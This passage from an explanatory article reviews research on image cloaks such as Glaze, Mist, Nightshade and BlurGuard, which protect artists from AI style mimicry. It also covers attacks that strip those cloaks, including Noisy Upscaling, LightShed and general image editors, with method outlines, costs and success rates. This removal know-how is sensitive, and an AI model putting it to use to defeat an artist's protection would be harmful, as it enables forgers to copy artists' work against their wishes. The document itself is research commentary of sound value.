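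The main study tested an older version of Glaze, from the 1.1 series. Hönig and colleagues also ran small checks on Glaze 2.0 and the second version of Mist, using one artist's work, and concluded that both were also vulnerable to their methods. Glaze's makers confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had some effect on version 2.0 and released version 2.1 in response. Because protection varies so much from artist to artist, these checks show that the newer cloaks can fail but can't establish how often.

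## Repaired cloaks, newer attacks and the dispute over imperfect protection

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the Glaze team before publishing them. When the attack became public in June 2024, the team responded with a note and a new version of the tool. It mainly objected that Noisy Upscaling removes the artist's work along with the cloak, so a forger who removes more of the cloak loses more of the style. The team found the worst damage on faces, textured art and high-contrast art. Flat, smooth styles lost less, so they were easier to copy, especially those that the base models could already reproduce well, such as anime.

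The team is right that the method discards detail, but this may not matter much to a forger. In Hönig and colleagues' study, upscaling uncloaked art made almost no difference to how annotators judged the forgeries. That result was an average over ten artists, though, so the forgeries of one or two of them could still have been much worse.

Glaze 2.1 added what the team called short-term tweaks against Noisy Upscaling, with a stronger update to follow. The team posted sample results for detailed photographs, heavily textured art and art with smooth or flat colours, but no scores or ratings. It first tested its own version of the attack, then added results from Hönig and colleagues' code, which produced better pictures than the team's version. A few samples can't show how much 2.1 helps a typical artist, because protection varies so much between artists. The current version is 2.2. The team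 announces it on Glaze's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, with support for newer graphics cards, and doesn't claim that it resists attacks better.

### Learning the cloak from the tool

The Glaze team tells artists that attackers will struggle to find the hidden "dimension" its cloak works along, because that dimension differs from picture to picture. But two cloaks that differ at every pixel can still share features, because the same software made both.

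Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues exploited this in *LightShed* (2025). Anyone can run a public cloaking tool on ordinary pictures and get a clean and a cloaked version of each. LightShed trains a network on such pairs to pick out the cloak. Given a new cloaked picture x_c, the network estimates the cloak, δ̂, and subtracts it:

x′ = x_c − δ̂(x_c)

Suppose a cloak raises a pixel's brightness from 100 to 108. If the network estimates the change as 7, subtracting it gives 101. Noisy Upscaling would replace the pixel with a guess, so LightShed should in principle keep more of the brushwork. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' adaptive training exploited the same weakness, using other people's photos to teach a model to ignore Fawkes.

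LightShed's best-known result concerns Nightshade, another cloak from the Glaze laboratory. Nightshade is designed to damage the model, so that it connects words in a prompt with the wrong things, rather than to hide a style as Glaze does. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed removes the cloaks effectively, and that a single network can recognise cloaks from several tools.

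Detection alone might suit some artists. If a company found Nightshade pictures in its training data and threw them out, it would be doing what those artists wanted. Removing the protection from the pictures is a greater threat to them, because it lets the company or a forger train on the art anyway.

### General image models as cloak removers

By 2026, forgers no longer needed a special method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues took models that alter a picture according to a text instruction and asked them to clean up protected pictures. They tried four open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator, without adapting any of them to a particular cloak.

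The open models compress the picture, then rebuild it based on their training on huge numbers of clean pictures. The compression tends to remove the cloak, and nothing in that training would lead the models to restore it. Newer and larger models generally removed more of the cloak, so the cloaks on pictures already posted may keep getting less effective even if nobody works on attacking them.

The study's eight cases covered six protection schemes. Only Mist protects art styles, and the researchers did not test Glaze.

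| Scheme | Purpose | Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Prevent style mimicry | Pictures with the right genre in a classifier's top three | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| UnGANable | Prevent deepfakes of a face | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 78% |
| SIREN | Reveal that a model trained on a picture | Generated pictures traced | 100% | 2% |
| PRC | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
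| Tree-Ring | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 68% |
| VINE | Watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

The Mist result comes from models finetuned on 19 Van Gogh paintings. An older specialised attack, INSIGHT, reached 48.2% on the same test. The Glaze team's objections to IMPRESS apply here too, since the base model had already learned Van Gogh's style and a genre classifier can assign the right genre to a poor imitation. The classifier ranked the right genre first for only 4.1% of the pictures, and there is no score for uncloaked paintings to compare this with.

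Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with Noisy Upscaling and LightShed on Mist-cloaked photos of cats. They taught a model a new word for each set of five photos and used that word to generate more cat pictures, which 21 people then judged. On every measure of how well the pictures showed a cat, GPT-4o beat both other methods in at least 87% of pairs. It usually beat pictures made from uncloaked photos as well.

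This is weak evidence about removing art cloaks, because the cloak had done little harm that a remover could undo. Pictures made from Mist-cloaked photos with no clean-up were noisier than those from uncloaked photos, but raters found no significant difference on the other measures. Noisy Upscaling made the pictures worse, with raters seeing more detail in the uncloaked version in 93% of pairs, compared with 59% when nobody had tried to remove the cloak. GPT-4o's success may also come partly from redrawing the photos to look better, which is fine for a picture of a generic cat but not for a forger who wants to keep the artist's brushwork.

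The researchers then tried to repair two of the schemes by taking the remover into account when computing the protection. With the repaired UnGANable, only three of 17 pictures survived the attack, and with the repaired SIREN, tracing still fell from 99% to zero. Neither scheme is an art-style cloak, but the failures suggest that knowing about an attack is not enough to defend against it.

### When the forger uses a different model

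A cloak that fails to transfer to another model usually just has no effect there. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues argue in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) that with image generators, this failure can also defeat the cloak on other models. A generator that the cloak does not mislead can rebuild the picture without it, and the forger can then use the clean copy in any other model, including the one the cloak was computed on.

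They tested this with 2,100 edits and six cloaks, including Mist but not Glaze. Cloaks computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 still disrupted edits in version 2.0, so switching versions was not enough to defeat them. The researchers then built a cleaner from FLUX, which has a different internal design. They trained it on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with random noise added, none of them cloaked. Training took about four hours on one graphics card, and cleaning took about a minute per picture.

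The researchers compared edits of cloaked pictures with edits of the originals using FID, a score for how much two sets of pictures differ. For pictures cloaked with Mist, the score was 72 before cleaning and 30 after. Uncloaked pictures scored 19 after the same cleaning, so much of the remaining difference probably came from the cleaner. When the team computed three cloaks on a newer surrogate model, closer in design to FLUX, the cleaner still removed much of their effect.

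To test style mimicry, Zhao and colleagues trained models on the work of three artists and had a classifier identify the genre of the pictures the models produced. The classifier was right for 0.7% of pictures when the training art was cloaked with Mist, 99.3% when the cloaked art was cleaned first, and 99.7% when the art was never cloaked. JPEG compression alone raised accuracy on cloaked art to 90.3%, though the resulting pictures were of lower quality. The cloaks in this test were only about half as strong as Mist's default, which made the styles easier to copy.

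The JPEG result seems to conflict with *PREEMPT* (2026), in which Tang and Bharati conclude that routine processing alone rarely defeats these protections. They measured how similar a cloaked picture was to its original, before any AI model had used it. For Mist, the similarity was 0.90 before JPEG compression and 0.89 after, so compression did not restore the original. But a change can remain in a picture without affecting a model that trains on it. Zhao and colleagues' test is more relevant to artists because it measured what the models produced.

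Some current services can imitate a picture supplied with the prompt, without finetuning. The Glaze team designed its tool to protect against finetuning and warns that it gives little protection to styles the base model has already learned. Neither of these 2026 attack studies tested style copying from a reference picture, but Zhao and colleagues gave cloaked pictures to five other editors, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and reported edits about as good as those of clean pictures. They showed only examples, such as moving a kitten indoors, but these suggest that the services could interpret the pictures despite the cloaks.

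### A cloak made to survive purification

The best evidence for a more durable cloak comes from *BlurGuard* (2025), by Kim, Nam and colleagues. They observe that purifiers remove whatever looks unlike an ordinary picture. Earlier cloaks are easy to remove because they add many high-frequency changes, which vary sharply from one pixel to the next. People barely notice these changes, but ordinary pictures contain much less variation at that scale.

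Suppose a cloak raises one pixel's brightness by 8, lowers the next by 8, and so on along the row. Averaging neighbouring pixels cancels the pattern. If the cloak instead raises a whole patch by 8, the same averaging leaves most of the change in place.

BlurGuard blurs the cloak but not the picture underneath. It divides the picture into regions, such as a bird and the sky behind it, and gives each its own amount of blur:

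x̂ = x + Σ M_r · G(δ, σ_r)

Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the cloaked picture and δ is the cloak before blurring. M_r selects region r, and G blurs the cloak there by an amount σ_r. The software chooses the blur so that the balance of coarse and fine variation stays close to the original's. It then computes the cloak, with a penalty for changing that balance.

Kim and colleagues tested BlurGuard and earlier cloaks against seven purification methods, including Noisy Upscaling, DiffPure and IMPRESS. They scored each cloak by the method that weakened it most. In the main image-editing test, BlurGuard kept 93% of its original effect, while the best earlier cloak kept 48%.

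These percentages exaggerate the difference, because BlurGuard started with a much weaker effect. Its FID fell from 116 to 108, while the others started between 189 and 256 and ended between 91 and 98. After purification, BlurGuard was only about 10% ahead of the next-best method. Adding its blurring to Mist worked better, raising Mist's FID after purification from 91 to 138.

The gain did not clearly carry over to style mimicry. In a test with five artists, Mist scored 194 after purification, BlurGuard 182 and Glaze 170. BlurGuard's cloak was less visible than Mist's, so BlurGuard might do better if the two were equally visible, but Kim and colleagues did not test that.

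They also did not test an attack designed against BlurGuard, and none seems to have appeared by December 2026. BlurGuard's code is public, so a forger could make pairs of clean and cloaked images and train a remover on them, as LightShed does. VINE, which also avoids high frequencies, shows why such a test matters. It resisted the general image models better than the other schemes in Pleimling and colleagues' study. But the researchers then noticed that VINE's changes were concentrated near the edges of the picture, and cropping the picture very slightly reduced detection from 100% to 7%.

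### Whether an imperfect cloak helps artists

The Glaze team understood Hönig and colleagues to be saying that imperfect protection is worse than none and that nobody should release tools that might later fail. It disagreed, pointing out that spam filters, firewalls and antivirus software are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team argued that artists are being harmed now and that even temporary protection can help them.

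LightShed's researchers are more critical of the existing tools, writing in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk, and that she hoped to work with others on stronger tools.

The comparison with spam filters works for art that an artist has not yet posted. An update can help a filter catch messages like those it missed, and an improved cloak can likewise protect paintings posted later. But, as with face photos, a better cloak does not protect copies that someone has already saved.

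The team replies that artists will update their tools and cloak their art again. Suppose an artist has 60 pictures online cloaked with Glaze 1.1 and replaces them with versions cloaked with 2.1. This helps against a forger who finds only the new versions, but not against one who already saved 20 of the old ones, since 20 can be enough to copy a style. Old copies may also survive in training collections and on other people's pages. An artist who posted a lot of uncloaked work before these tools existed has a bigger problem because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a forger can use the clean copies.

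A cloak that eventually fails can still help an artist by delaying copying. A painter who gets two more years of commissions before anyone can copy their style has gained two years of income. The Glaze team hopes its tools will protect artists until laws catch up. That could take a long time, since copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. The LightShed team notes that lawyers raised this point in 2025, when ChatGPT users began making pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli.

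The delay a cloak provides depends on the forger. Tang and Bharati found that cloaks still disrupted edits by an older model when nobody tried to remove them, so they may stop some people who don't know why their edits fail. But removal has become quick and inexpensive. Zhao and colleagues' cleaner takes a minute per picture, and Pleimling and colleagues spent about $73 on GPT-4o for their whole study.

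The argument about false confidence depends on what artists would do without a cloak. Those who would have posted their work anyway lose some time and a little image quality, and benefit from any protection the cloak gives. But an artist who would have kept the work private can end up worse off if they post it because they trust the cloak, and the cloak then fails.

Suppose 100 artists use a cloak, 10 of them would not have posted without it, and each posted portfolio attracts one forger. Without the cloak, 90 artists post and all 90 suffer mimicry. If the cloak stops 30% of forgers, all 100 post and 70 suffer mimicry. If it stops only 5%, 95 do. In this simple case, a cloak reduces mimicry only if the share of forgers it stops exceeds the share of users who would otherwise have kept their work private. Even if mimicry rises, some of those 10 artists may think the new customers were worth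 the risk.

Neither side gives a measurement of that second share. The Glaze team says that most or all artists understand the fight is ongoing, but cites no survey. LightShed's experiments tested pictures, not artists' beliefs. Glaze and Nightshade together have more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the LightShed team, but downloads don't show whether people trust the tools or post more because of them.

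The Glaze team gives artists mixed messages on its website. It warns that protection may not last and lists Noisy Upscaling as a known attack, but it also says on the same page that cropping, compressing, smoothing or adding noise to a picture does not break Glaze. Adding noise alone may not break it, but adding noise and then upscaling greatly weakened version 1.1. An artist who reads only the reassuring part could easily overestimate the protection.

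The team also keeps Glaze's code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, and Cao and colleagues did have to rebuild Glaze from its published description to test IMPRESS. But LightShed needs only the tool's output, and Noisy Upscaling and the general image models need no information about the cloak. Closed code also makes independent testing harder, so artists who use Glaze have less outside evidence about how well it works against the newest attacks. Pleimling and colleagues favoured schemes with public code, which may be why they tested Mist and not Glaze.
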